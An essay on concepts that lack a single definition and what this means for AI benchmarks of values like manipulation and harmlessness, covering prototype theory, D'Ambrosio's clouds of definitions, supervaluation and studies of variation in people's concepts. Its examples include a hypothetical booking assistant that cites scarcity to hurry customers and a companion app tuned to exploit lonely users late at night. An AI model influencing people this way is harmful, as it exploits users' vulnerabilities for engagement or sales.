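# Concepts Without a Single Definition and the Evaluation of Human Values in AI

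## Definitions, concepts and benchmarks

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Some benchmarks are named after skills, such as arithmetic or coding, and others after things people value or condemn, such as fairness, harmlessness, toxicity or manipulation. Words of the second kind are hard to define, a problem much older than AI. People use them confidently and often agree about the clear cases, but nobody has produced definitions that everyone accepts. One explanation is that no such definitions exist, because each person learned the word from different experience and the concept consists of many people's overlapping uses. Whether this is right, and what a test of "fairness" could measure if it is, depends on what concepts are and how people build benchmarks.

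### The classical theory

A concept is what a person uses to sort things into kinds and reason about them. Someone with the concept of a bird can recognize birds and infer that one sitting on a fence may fly away. What determines whether a thing falls under a concept?

In the traditional view, called the classical theory, a definition determines what falls under a concept. It lists conditions that are each necessary, meaning that nothing falls under the concept without meeting them, and together sufficient, meaning that anything that meets them all falls under it. For example, a triangle is a closed plane figure with three straight sides, so a figure with a curved side is not a triangle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, the conditions must hold across possible worlds as well as in this one, which excludes properties that examples of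 a concept share only by chance. Even if every triangle ever drawn happened to be smaller than a football pitch, size would not be part of the definition.

Law also supplies working examples. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, the psychologist James Hampton (2024) recalls a judge's instructions to a London jury on which he served. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jurors had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that someone had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew it was stolen. Legislatures write such definitions to reduce vagueness, but they have to keep revising them because no one foresees every case. Hampton gives the example of electric scooters on city streets, which made rule-makers revisit their rules.

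On this view, a concept has an extension, the set of things that fall under it, and an intension, the set of properties that decide which things those are. For "sport", the extension includes football and tennis, while the intension includes being competitive and involving physical exertion. The intension fixes the extension, so changing the intension can change the extension. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union voted for a new definition of "planet" that reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet. Two people may agree about every example they have discussed while relying on different properties, and discover the difference only when they disagree about a new example.

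The classical theory has several strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that it uses one set of conditions to account for learning, categorisation and reference: a learner acquires the concept by assembling the conditions, a person categorises a thing by checking it against them, and the word refers to whatever meets them. The theory also suits a very old way of doing philosophy, in which someone proposes a definition and others look for counterexamples. Its defenders meant it to cover truth, goodness, freedom and justice as well as triangles.

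Philosophers have seldom succeeded in finding definitions for concepts. For a long time they defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but do not look like knowledge. In a standard case of this type, a person reads the right time off a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she is right only by luck. Dozens of papers later, philosophers mostly agree that the old definition is wrong or incomplete, but they have not agreed on a replacement. "Knowledge" may still have a definition that is hard to find, but this record has led many philosophers to take seriously the possibility that most concepts do not have one.

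### Family resemblance and prototypes

The best-known argument that a concept can lack a single definition concerns the word "game". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks readers to "look and see whether there is anything common to all" games instead of assuming that there must be. Amusement is not common to all of them, since serious chess is hardly amusing in the way noughts and crosses is. Neither is competition, since patience has one player and a child throwing a ball at a wall has no opponent. Skill and luck play different parts in different games, and the skill in tennis is unlike the skill in chess. Wittgenstein finds a network of overlapping similarities, which he calls family resemblances because build, features and gait run through a family in the same way, without any one of them appearing in every member. He also compares such a concept to a thread,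 which is strong because many fibres overlap, though no single fibre runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein considers the objection that games do have something in common, because each has at least one of the features on a long list. He replies that this is only playing with words, like saying that the overlapping of the fibres is something that runs through the whole thread. He also denies that the missing boundary is a defect. People use the word "game" perfectly well without one, and anyone who needs a boundary can draw it "for a special purpose", just as a pace can be fixed at 75 centimetres although people measured in paces before anyone did so. He later gives an example that will be familiar to anyone who has written instructions for a test. Someone says "Shew the children a game", the other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first protests that he didn't mean that sort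 of game. He is sincere, even though he need never have thought of excluding dice when he gave the instruction.

Psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis measured this idea in six experiments, reported in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They tested whether the members of a category that people find most typical are those that share the most attributes with the other members. Participants listed attributes for items that other people had rated for typicality, and the ratings correlated strongly with how many attributes an item shared with the rest of its category. The lists of items, reprinted by the textbook publisher Macmillan, run from orange and apple down to tomato and olive for fruit, and from car and truck down to wheelbarrow and elevator for vehicles. People also classify typical members faster, and are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is.

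Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, replaces the definition with a weighted sum. As Hampton, in *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, sets it out, a concept consists of a set of properties, each with a weight for how much it counts, and a threshold. In symbols, an item belongs when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where each x is 1 if the item has the property and 0 if it lacks it, each w is the weight of that property, and t is the threshold. Suppose that for one person the concept of sport gives competition a weight of 2, training 1 and physical exertion 3, with a threshold of 4. Football has all three properties, scores 6 and is a sport. Chess has the first two, scores 3 and is not. A second person has the same threshold but swaps the weights of competition and exertion. Football still scores 6, but chess now scores 4 and gets in. The two of them could talk about football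 for years without noticing that they differ. (A classical definition is the special case in which the threshold equals the sum of all the weights, so that every property becomes necessary.)

The theory implies that judgments should be unstable near the threshold, and experiments have found that they are. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had thirty students judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends, and they often changed their own answers about such items between sessions. In one of Hampton's studies, 54% of a sample called an elevator a vehicle, while 80% of another sample from the same population accepted it as a machine that is a vehicle. Any machine that is a vehicle is also a vehicle, so the wording of the question changed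 where people drew the boundary.

Prototypes cannot fully explain how people use concepts. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, still call it a dog, so they are relying on more than visible features. Combined concepts are also hard to explain with prototypes, because people expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured but don't expect this of pets or fish in general. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many psychologists now accept that people use different kinds of stored information on different occasions, including prototypes, remembered examples and small theories of how things work.

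These experiments are also compatible with concepts having definitions. The classical theory does not explain typicality effects, but they do not contradict it. A person can also be wrong about a word's meaning. On most philosophical accounts, someone who thinks that arthritis can strike a muscle is still talking about arthritis but is mistaken about it, and a doctor can correct them. It is much less clear whether anything could correct a person's use of "fair" in the same way, and experiments on fruit and furniture cannot settle that question.

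### How people build a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it is identical to the reference answer.

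Evaluation begins with choosing a property to measure and defining it. Test designers call the property the construct, and the degree to which a test measures it construct validity. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of ten national and regional governments working on AI measurement, tells evaluators to give "a precise and operational definition" of what they are measuring and to acknowledge whatever they leave out. Its example is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The guidance deals largely with capabilities and leaves aside tests of how a model tends to behave, where many questions about values arise. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% came with a definition, but they classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested because the phenomenon has either many possible definitions or no clear one. They single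 out alignment benchmarks, which aim to measure how well a model's conduct fits what people want of it, as often falling into this group, and give "harmlessness" as the example.

The builders next need items, the individual questions or texts. In the same review, 43.3% of benchmarks included items that their builders wrote by hand, 42.6% took items from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% included items that a language model generated (many did more than one). The items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items. For a contested word the choice matters a good deal, because people would agree almost perfectly on a test of "vehicle" that contained only cars and trucks but would disagree on one full of elevators and skates.

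Each item then needs a right answer, or label. The label for a sum follows from arithmetic, but the label for a value word has to come from somebody's judgment, usually that of annotators, who read and rate the items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had the model Grok 4.1 write 600 sentences of varying toxicity, recruited people through the survey platform Prolific to rate them, and combined each sentence's ratings into one "ground truth" score. It kept 521 sentences for testing and drew worked examples for some of the tested models from the other 79, preferring sentences on which the raters broadly agreed. This is sensible if the examples are meant to be unambiguous, but it also means that they contain little of the disagreement found in the harder sentences a model will meet. Combining several ratings into one label, sometimes called a gold label, also means that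 the final score doesn't reflect how much the raters differed.

Once the items and labels are in place, benchmark builders most often score a model by exact match, which 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used for at least part of their scoring. Exact match works when the model has to pick an option or produce a number. When the model writes freely, a person or a program has to grade the text, and 17.1% of the benchmarks used another language model as a judge. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and by 2026 NAAIMES described automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to evaluation. The judge model usually works from a rubric, a written set of criteria for each level of score, and NAAIMES tells evaluators to check its grades against human judgments on a representative sample. Using a judge model therefore still requires human judgment, both to write the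 rubric and to supply the grades against which the judge is checked.

Finally, the builders combine the item scores into a total, most simply an average, and publish it under the name of the property. These totals have practical uses. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, issued with draft guidance in January 2026, the US standards agency NIST calls automated benchmarks a common measurement instrument and expects sound evaluation to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy and deploy.

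GSM8K scores are fairly easy to interpret because people agree on the answers to its school problems, even if they dispute whether the problems capture "reasoning". "Manipulation" is harder to score. A test item might describe a booking assistant that truthfully tells a hesitant customer only two rooms are left, because it has learned that this hurries people along. One annotator may see no manipulation, since the statement is true and the customer might want to know it, while another may see a clear case, since the assistant meant to cut her thinking short. The benchmark's builders can settle the disagreement with a rubric, which amounts to stating an intension, and the score then measures how well a model conforms to their definition. Or they can use the label most annotators chose, which samples the extension as those particular people see it, and the score then measures how well the model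 matches that majority. Either score would be reported as "manipulation", though a model could do well on one and badly on the other. When a value word has no single definition, a benchmark's name is therefore not enough to establish what it measures.

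## A concept as a cloud of pointers

Even if "manipulation" has no single definition, people go on using the word, and each of them applies it in some particular way. Call one person's way of applying a word a *pointer*. Experience forms it: the cases other people labelled in her hearing, the corrections she received, the salesmen and relatives she has had to deal with. Someone who met the word in stories about con men will probably apply it a little differently from someone who met it in a quarrel with a parent. The *cloud* is the whole set of pointers that go under one word in a population. They have to overlap, or the word would be useless, but they don't have to coincide. (Programmers use "pointer" for a stored memory address, and AI alignment researchers have a "pointers problem", about how to direct a machine at the things people care about. Neither sense is relevant here.)

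A pointer is a habit that its owner may be unable to put into words. A *conception* is a definite reading of a concept that someone can state, such as "a manipulator must intend to manipulate". Many people's pointers may fit the same conception, though a person's pointer may not fit any conception exactly. The *core* of a concept consists of the cases on which all the conceptions in the cloud agree, including those they all exclude. The *fringe* consists of the cases on which they disagree. This picture leaves open whether the pointers also share a target that some people see better than others.

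### What the cloud contains

In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, the philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio uses a cloud to represent a set of definitions. He argues that many English words, including "manipulation" and "see", each have a cloud of closely related definitions, all of them admissible, and that the conventions of English at a given time determine which definitions belong to it. His definitions are conceptions in the terms above. He takes each one to be an intension, which is a function that gives the things the word applies to in each possible world. When someone uses the word, the context may narrow the cloud, though often not to a single definition. On this account, a definition can presumably be admissible before anyone adopts it, and a speaker who has never considered the unusual cases may use the word without having settled on any one definition.

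A cloud can also consist of examples arranged by similarity. Monaco (2015), in *About Point Cloud Objects*, quotes a passage in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter assigns each word a region in a conceptual space. Hofstadter prefers to picture this region as a molecule in which two, three or more nuclei share one irregular electron cloud, though he sees some truth in the simplest image, a single atomic nucleus with a round cloud that thins out with distance. This kind of cloud, which is closely related to prototype theory, can exist in a single mind.

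A cloud of pointers, by contrast, consists of different people's uses of a word. Researchers can count these uses, which makes this version the most useful for measurement. It also includes misunderstandings. A child who thinks that "manipulation" means any kind of lying has a pointer in this cloud, whereas D'Ambrosio's cloud would leave out her definition if the conventions of English exclude it.

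These clouds can differ. If everyone in one town treated unintended influence as manipulation, the town's pointers would match on that question, but the narrower definition would still be acceptable in English at large. An example can also be far from typical without causing disagreement. A penguin is an odd sort of bird, but hardly anyone who knows about penguins denies that it is one.

### The argument from "manipulation"

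D'Ambrosio came to his view after audiences and reviewers rejected one of his own definitions. He had proposed that manipulation is, roughly, intentional and covertly non-cooperative influence. The published version, *A theory of manipulative speech* (2026), builds on two norms of conversation associated with the philosopher Paul Grice: speakers should cooperate, and they should be open about what they are doing. A manipulative speaker breaks the first norm by pursuing her goals at her audience's expense, and the second by taking steps to appear cooperative. Some people objected that this made manipulation always intentional, some that it made manipulation always deceptive, and some that it left out manipulating people for their own good (which he denies). He could have patched the definition, but he expected someone else to find counterexamples to any patched version.

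He begins his argument by saying that there are perhaps twenty competing definitions of manipulation, with little or no convergence among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often because it is hidden. Others define it as trickery, which leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion. Several philosophers define it as either trickery or pressure. A few, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) also starts from the position that there is no single definition, but offers a working one: influence that does not respect its victim's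 capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

He next assumes that these definitions classify ordinary cases the same way. He contrasts an exclusive definition of manipulation, which requires intent, with an inclusive one, which doesn't. Everything that meets the exclusive definition also meets the inclusive one, so two people who hold them will disagree only about unintended manipulation, which he thinks is less common. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago hides his purpose, acts deliberately and leads Othello into false suspicions, so he counts as a manipulator whether or not manipulation requires intent, secrecy or deception.

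D'Ambrosio may overestimate how much people agree. People commonly call peer pressure, nagging and guilt-trips manipulation, but these are hard to fit into a definition that requires secrecy. The fringe may therefore include many ordinary cases as well as philosophers' oddities. This doesn't damage his argument, which requires only enough agreement for people to use the same word without noticing their differences.

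The definitions disagree about borderline cases, including whether manipulation can be open. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses the view of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum that manipulation is hidden influence, and cites a counterexample from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city too dangerous, repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Klenk counts this as manipulation even though nothing about it is hidden. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, also uses unconcealed emotional manipulation as a counterexample to definitions that require deception.

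People also disagree about whether manipulation requires conscious intent. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne thinks Joan manipulates them, but someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny it. Those who define manipulation as trickery disagree about whose standards matter. Suppose a man sincerely believes in a danger that does not exist and frightens his neighbour about it. The neighbour's fear is unwarranted, but the man thinks it is warranted. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

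The last premise is that the conventions of English do not select a single intension. D'Ambrosio argues that communities of English speakers use words differently, so English as a whole cannot have a convention strict enough to do so. In his own surveys on "see", with samples of more than 300 people, respondents disagreed substantially about, in effect, whether someone who hallucinates a tiger sees a tiger.

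He concludes that the rival definitions are all admissible, and that a philosopher who offers one is choosing it for a purpose (Rudolf Carnap called a definition of this kind an explication). A counterexample from the fringe of the concept then shows only that the objector has a different conception. People can also seem to agree when they don't. Two people who say that we must "save democracy" may have different things in mind, which the philosopher Steffen Koch calls merely verbal agreement.

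The argument depends mostly on the claim about conventions. Without that claim, one definition of manipulation could still be right and nineteen sets of philosophers could be mistaken.

### Hard questions and natural properties

One could object that disagreement shows only that philosophy is hard. People have disagreed about free will for a very long time, and few conclude that there is nothing to be right about. D'Ambrosio accepts this for many philosophical problems but not for definitions. He would call a definition available or unavailable, given how people currently categorize things, and better or worse for a given interest, rather than true or false. Some people think competent speakers already know the definition implicitly, but he answers that so many definitions would not have proliferated if they did.

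That answer is a little hasty, because twenty definitions of manipulation could be imperfect descriptions of one shared pattern. Similarly, native speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and linguists who formulate such a rule differently may all be describing the same one. The comparison works less well for disagreements about cases. Speakers mostly agree about whether a simple sentence is grammatical even while linguists argue about why, but people who have thought hard about manipulation disagree about whether particular acts are manipulative. In an example from Moti Gorin that Klenk also uses, a man openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion. Klenk finds this clearly manipulative, but the definition of manipulation as hidden influence excludes it.

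The cloud picture can explain why counterexamples sometimes work. A counterexample can refute a definition when it comes from the core of the cloud. The stopped clock counted against the old definition of knowledge because philosophers largely agreed about the case. Similarly, a definition of manipulation that included every honest argument would be wrong. Cases from the fringe can only distinguish a definition from its rivals.

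It also helps to ask whether two people would still disagree if they stopped using the word. They might agree that Janice's father openly and deliberately used her guilt. If they then have no further disagreement, they differed only over the word. If they still disagree about whether he wronged her, part of the dispute was moral, and no definition will resolve it. Calling something "manipulation" usually expresses disapproval, so D'Ambrosio's diagnosis that such disputes are often not substantive fits "see" better than "manipulation".

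Another objection is that a word's meaning can depend on facts its users don't know. People talked about gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, and on a common view they were talking about the same metal we are. Philosophers call such words natural-kind terms, words that pick out real divisions in nature. Perhaps "manipulation" works the same way. People would apply it to clear cases, and it would then cover everything that shares the essential feature of those cases, even if people were wrong about what that feature is. Much of the cloud would then consist of mistakes about what manipulation is.

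D'Ambrosio replies that a clear case has too many features for pointing at it to settle which ones matter. Iago's conduct, for example, is intentional, secret and deceptive. The objector can add that words tend to refer to the most natural property available, an idea known as reference magnetism. But D'Ambrosio says he has no idea whether manipulation that requires intent is a more natural property than manipulation that doesn't. Inclusive definitions often look like lists joined by "or", which makes them seem less natural, but he doubts that this holds in general.

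There may still be something to find, even though he has no idea what it is. Robert Noggle has proposed one candidate, that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this account, trickery induces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure induces a person to act against her own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether his treatment of pressure will convince people. If it did, those who believe in a natural property could say what that property is, but they would still have to explain why everyone's word refers to it.

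With gold, part of the explanation may be that speakers defer to scientists, an idea that *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) mentions in its discussion of natural kinds. No group of experts on manipulation commands similar deference. Shapiro and Roberts also stress that classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have better reason to group them with oranges. The objection may therefore still apply to "manipulation", but nobody has yet shown that the word works like "gold".

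### Vagueness, polysemy and open texture

Philosophers have several names for words with unsettled boundaries, the most familiar being vagueness. "Tall" is vague because height comes in degrees and ordinary usage doesn't fix how much is enough. Shapiro and Roberts offer 1.835 metres as a possible cut-off for a man. In D'Ambrosio's cases, by contrast, the rival definitions differ over whether a feature is necessary at all. For example, two people can agree about how secret an influence was and still disagree about whether secrecy matters.

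This contrast is less sharp than it looks. Ackerman describes "manipulation" as having "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that the word is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. This kind of vagueness does not lie along a single scale. Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats manipulation as a cluster concept whose instances resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, and many of the features he lists, such as an influence's lack of transparency, also vary in degree. So a case may be in the fringe because people disagree about whether secrecy is required, because the influence is only somewhat secret, or for both reasons.

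A polysemous word has several related senses, and "manipulate" has more than one. "The pilot manipulated the controls and the passengers" sounds like a joke because it uses the verb in two senses at once. Linguists call this zeugma and use it to test whether a word has distinct senses. But "the salesman and the app both manipulated her" sounds normal, even if only the salesman meant to. D'Ambrosio doubts that linguists would say "manipulation" has twenty senses merely because philosophers have given it twenty definitions, though he allows that this depends on what one means by polysemy.

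He considers open texture the closest relative. Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and his German phrase for it means "the porosity of concepts". In Shapiro and Roberts's formulation, a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the thing determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined an apparent cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Would it be a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species? Nothing anyone has ever done with the word "cat" settles this. He also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. A more accurate rule can remedy the vagueness of "pink", he argued, but no definition can close every gap in advance. (D'Ambrosio traces the term to legal language, but Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open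 Texture*, shows that the legal scholar H.L.A. Hart carried it into law only in 1961.)

Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Hanoch Ben-Yami criticizes this description, and the word "mother" suggests why open texture and vagueness should be kept apart. "Mother" was never vague in the way "tall" is. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually brought it up. Once technology allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child, existing usage did not settle which was the "real" mother. Speakers may respond to such a case by making a collective decision, using the word in several senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

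A word has open texture when its usage so far doesn't settle whether it applies in some cases, which could happen even if all its users agreed completely. A cloud of pointers, by contrast, has a fringe because people give different answers about the cases there. Open texture can still produce a cloud when people extend a word to a new case in different ways.

The same may be happening to "manipulation" now. Suppose an algorithm tests many versions of an app's notifications and keeps those that make people stay longest. It could end up with some that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The encyclopedia entry lists several possible responses: drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that the app manipulates anyone, say that the app manipulates only in a looser sense, or look for carelessness instead of intent, either in how the influence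 operates or in the people who designed it.

### A model with a hundred people

A small model makes the cloud of pointers more exact. Take a group of n people and a case x. Let cᵢ(x) be 1 if person i counts the case as manipulation and 0 if she doesn't. The share of people who say yes is then

m(x) = [c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x)] / n

Suppose the pointers of 100 people fit three conceptions. For 55 of them, an influence must be intended and covert. Another 25 require only that it be covert. The remaining 20 count any influence that bypasses reasoning, which loosely means that it does not work by giving the person reasons to weigh. The figures are invented, but conceptions similar to all three appear in the literature.

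Here are four cases. A salesman steers the conversation towards burglaries to scare a customer into buying an alarm, and hides what he is doing. A companion app, automatically tuned to keep people online, ends up sending its warmest messages to lonely users late at night. Nobody at the company planned this, and the users don't notice it. Janice's father openly makes her feel guilty. A friend openly tells Janice why he thinks the trip is a bad idea.

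| Case | Intended and covert (55 people) | Covert (25 people) | Bypasses reasoning (20 people) | m(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate covert appeal to fear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covert exploitation of loneliness that nobody intended | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Open guilt-trip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Open argument | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The appeal to fear and the open argument belong to the core, since all three conceptions include the first and exclude the second. The app and the guilt-trip belong to the fringe. Two of the hundred people, picked at random, would disagree over the app half the time and over the guilt-trip about a third of the time.

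An m(x) of 0.45 means only that 45 of the 100 people said yes. It doesn't measure the degree to which the app is manipulation, and nobody in the group thinks the app is slightly less than half manipulative. It also isn't the probability that the app manipulates people, unless there is a right answer and the share of people who say yes happens to track it. A vague word could produce the same figure if all 100 people were unsure and each said yes 45% of the time. Asking them once would not distinguish the two situations, but asking the same people repeatedly could.

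The count also does not show the reasons behind it. A graphic health warning on a cigarette packet is open and intended, but if it works through fear rather than new information, the same 20 people will call it manipulation. It then scores 0.20, the same as the guilt-trip, though the two have little in common morally.

The conceptions in this example are nested, though in real life they need not be. The 25 accept everything the 55 accept, and the 20 accept everything the 25 accept (assuming that covert influence bypasses reasoning in their loose sense). This is why the cases line up from clearest to least clear. Now suppose that 30 of the 55 begin to accept any intended influence that bypasses reasoning, whether open or covert. The guilt-trip rises to 0.50 and overtakes the app, which stays at 0.45. People can then no longer be placed on a single scale from strict to lenient, because some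 accept the guilt-trip and reject the app while others do the reverse.

### Supervaluation

Philosophers of vagueness have a formal method, called supervaluation, for words with several equally good precise readings. It counts a statement as true if it holds on every admissible reading, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. D'Ambrosio doesn't commit to any formal treatment, but he notes that one can think of his definitions as "precisifications", the usual name for such readings.

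If the three conceptions in the example are the admissible readings, "the salesman manipulated his customer" is true and "the friend manipulated Janice" is false. "The app manipulates its users" and "Janice's father manipulated her" are neither true nor false. For these simple statements, supervaluation divides the cases exactly as core and fringe do.

This approach is more useful for compound statements. "Either the app manipulates its users or it doesn't" is true because it holds on all three readings. "If the father manipulated Janice, the app manipulates its users" is also true, because the only reading that includes the guilt-trip also includes the app. People can therefore reason together about fringe cases, and even establish some truths about them, without first choosing a definition. A drawback is that an "either-or" statement can be true even when neither half of it is.

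Supervaluation also doesn't depend on how many people hold each reading. If the largest and smallest groups swapped sizes, 20 people would require intent and secrecy, and 55 would count anything that bypasses reasoning. The app's score would rise from 0.45 to 0.80 and the guilt-trip's from 0.20 to 0.55, so a majority vote would reverse on both. The result under supervaluation would stay the same because the same three readings would still be admissible.

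The size of the core therefore depends on which readings are admissible. If every pointer in the population counts, one person can shrink the core. Suppose a new person thinks that any attempt to change someone's mind is manipulation. Including that person raises m for the open argument from 0 to about 0.01, so it is no longer true that the friend did not manipulate Janice. In a large enough population, there may be hardly any core left.

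D'Ambrosio relies on the conventions of English to exclude readings like this one, but those conventions consist largely of how people use words, so someone still has to decide how rare a use must be before it stops counting. That decision can change whether a claim comes out false. If a conception needed at least a quarter of the population behind it, the example would no longer include the conception of the 20 people who count anything that bypasses reasoning as manipulation. Both remaining conceptions exclude the open guilt-trip, so it would move from the fringe to the core, and it would be simply false that Janice's father manipulated her.

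## How far people's concepts differ

The example of the hundred people assumed three conceptions and an invented number of people holding each. For real words, it is hard to find out how many conceptions there are or how many people hold each one, because people can't list their concepts on request. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to estimate both from people's judgments about animals and politicians. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants in the population, and that people are mostly unaware of this. Their data show that people think about penguins in different ways, but show less clearly that people mean different things by "penguin".

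### Counting the variants

In 2019 the researchers recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Half answered questions about ten animals, including finch, penguin, seal and whale, and half about ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each person had one target word. Someone whose target was "finch" saw two of the other nine animals, say a whale and a penguin, and chose the one more similar to a finch. The other nine animals make 36 pairs, and each pair appeared twice. With each choice, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

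People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so they were clearly not clicking at random. The paper puts agreement between different people at 50% on average, with a range from 33% to 62%, and concludes that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be quite right. If a share p of a large group chooses the first of two options, two random members agree with probability

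p² + (1 − p)²

which is never less than one half. An average of 50% would therefore mean that people split evenly on practically every question, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale, and 33% would be impossible. The figure must measure something other than simple agreement between pairs. People probably do agree with themselves more than with each other, but these numbers don't establish by how much.

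To estimate how many variants of each concept there were, the researchers grouped people with a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process. The model treats people as customers who enter a restaurant one at a time, and each table represents one variant of the concept. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability that rises with the number of people already there, or starts a new one. In the researchers' version, if six of the nine people seated share a table, the tenth joins that table with probability 6/10 and starts a new table with probability 1/10.

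The seating rule favours a few large tables, but the model also weighs how well the tables explain the answers, since people at the same table should answer alike. An extra table has to improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The researchers also set the noise level so that two people at one table would agree 88% of the time, which is how often people agreed with themselves. Someone who wavers on a few questions therefore doesn't automatically get a separate table.

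With up to 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. A sample of this size probably misses rare variants, so the researchers borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who catches many species only once has probably missed others altogether. The Chao1 estimator puts a number on this:

estimated total = S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of clusters found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of clusters containing one person and f₂ is the number containing two. Suppose 90 people fall into eight clusters of sizes 52, 30, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Then f₁ is 4 and f₂ is 2, so the formula adds about 4 unseen variants to the 8 observed, giving about 12. If one person moved from the largest cluster to one of the pairs, f₂ would fall to 1 and the estimate would rise to about 16.

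The researchers used an extended version of this formula that also accounts for clusters of three and four people. Their counts and estimates ranged from about 5 to 50 variants per word. They excluded no participants, so a few careless ones, each alone in a cluster, could have raised the estimates considerably.

The chance that two random people share a variant depends much less on these rare clusters. In the made-up case, it is about 44% despite the eight clusters. The researchers estimate it at 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. A 70% chance requires at least 70% of people to hold the same variant, so for some animals, most people share a concept even by this measure.

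A second experiment, in 2021, used features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" twice each. They gave the same answer both times in 86% of cases. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The model found 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, close to the first experiment's figures. The researchers note that some people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

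Two different tasks gave similar counts, which is encouraging, but both relied on the same model. That model sorts people into types, so it would divide them into clusters even if they varied smoothly. The number of clusters would then depend partly on the noise setting. The 88% also comes from a single session, in which people may have remembered their earlier answers. If people are less consistent over longer periods, the model allowed for too little noise and may have produced too many clusters. The researchers think their counts are more likely to be too low, because they asked about few items and their participants were fairly similar.

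Marti and colleagues put the probability that a word has only one variant close to zero. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), which later used the same human data as a baseline for judging the variety of language models' answers, puts the probability of more than one variant at only 0.43 for the animals and 0.69 for the politicians. By those figures, a typical animal word is more likely than not to have a single variant. Both papers describe a Chinese restaurant process that prefers fewer clusters, so the difference presumably comes from how each team did the calculation. Until someone explains it, "ten to thirty" is best treated as a rough result of one method.

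Other evidence supports the more basic finding that people agree with themselves more than with each other. *Alignment Games* (2026) cites correlations of only 0.3 to 0.6 between people in the attributes they associate with a concept, compared with 0.80 for the same person tested twice, two weeks apart.

### How many people would agree with you?

In the first experiment, people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Most people who gave an answer that hardly anyone shared still thought they were in the majority. People's guesses rose only for answers that more than about 80% of people shared. Marti and colleagues call this a strong bias towards believing that others share one's concepts.

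Two thirds is also what a sensible person with no information would guess. Suppose she thinks beforehand that every possible split between the two answers is equally likely. Her own answer is then a sample of one, and it makes splits in favour of that answer more probable. If p is the share of people who give her answer, the share she should expect is

∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

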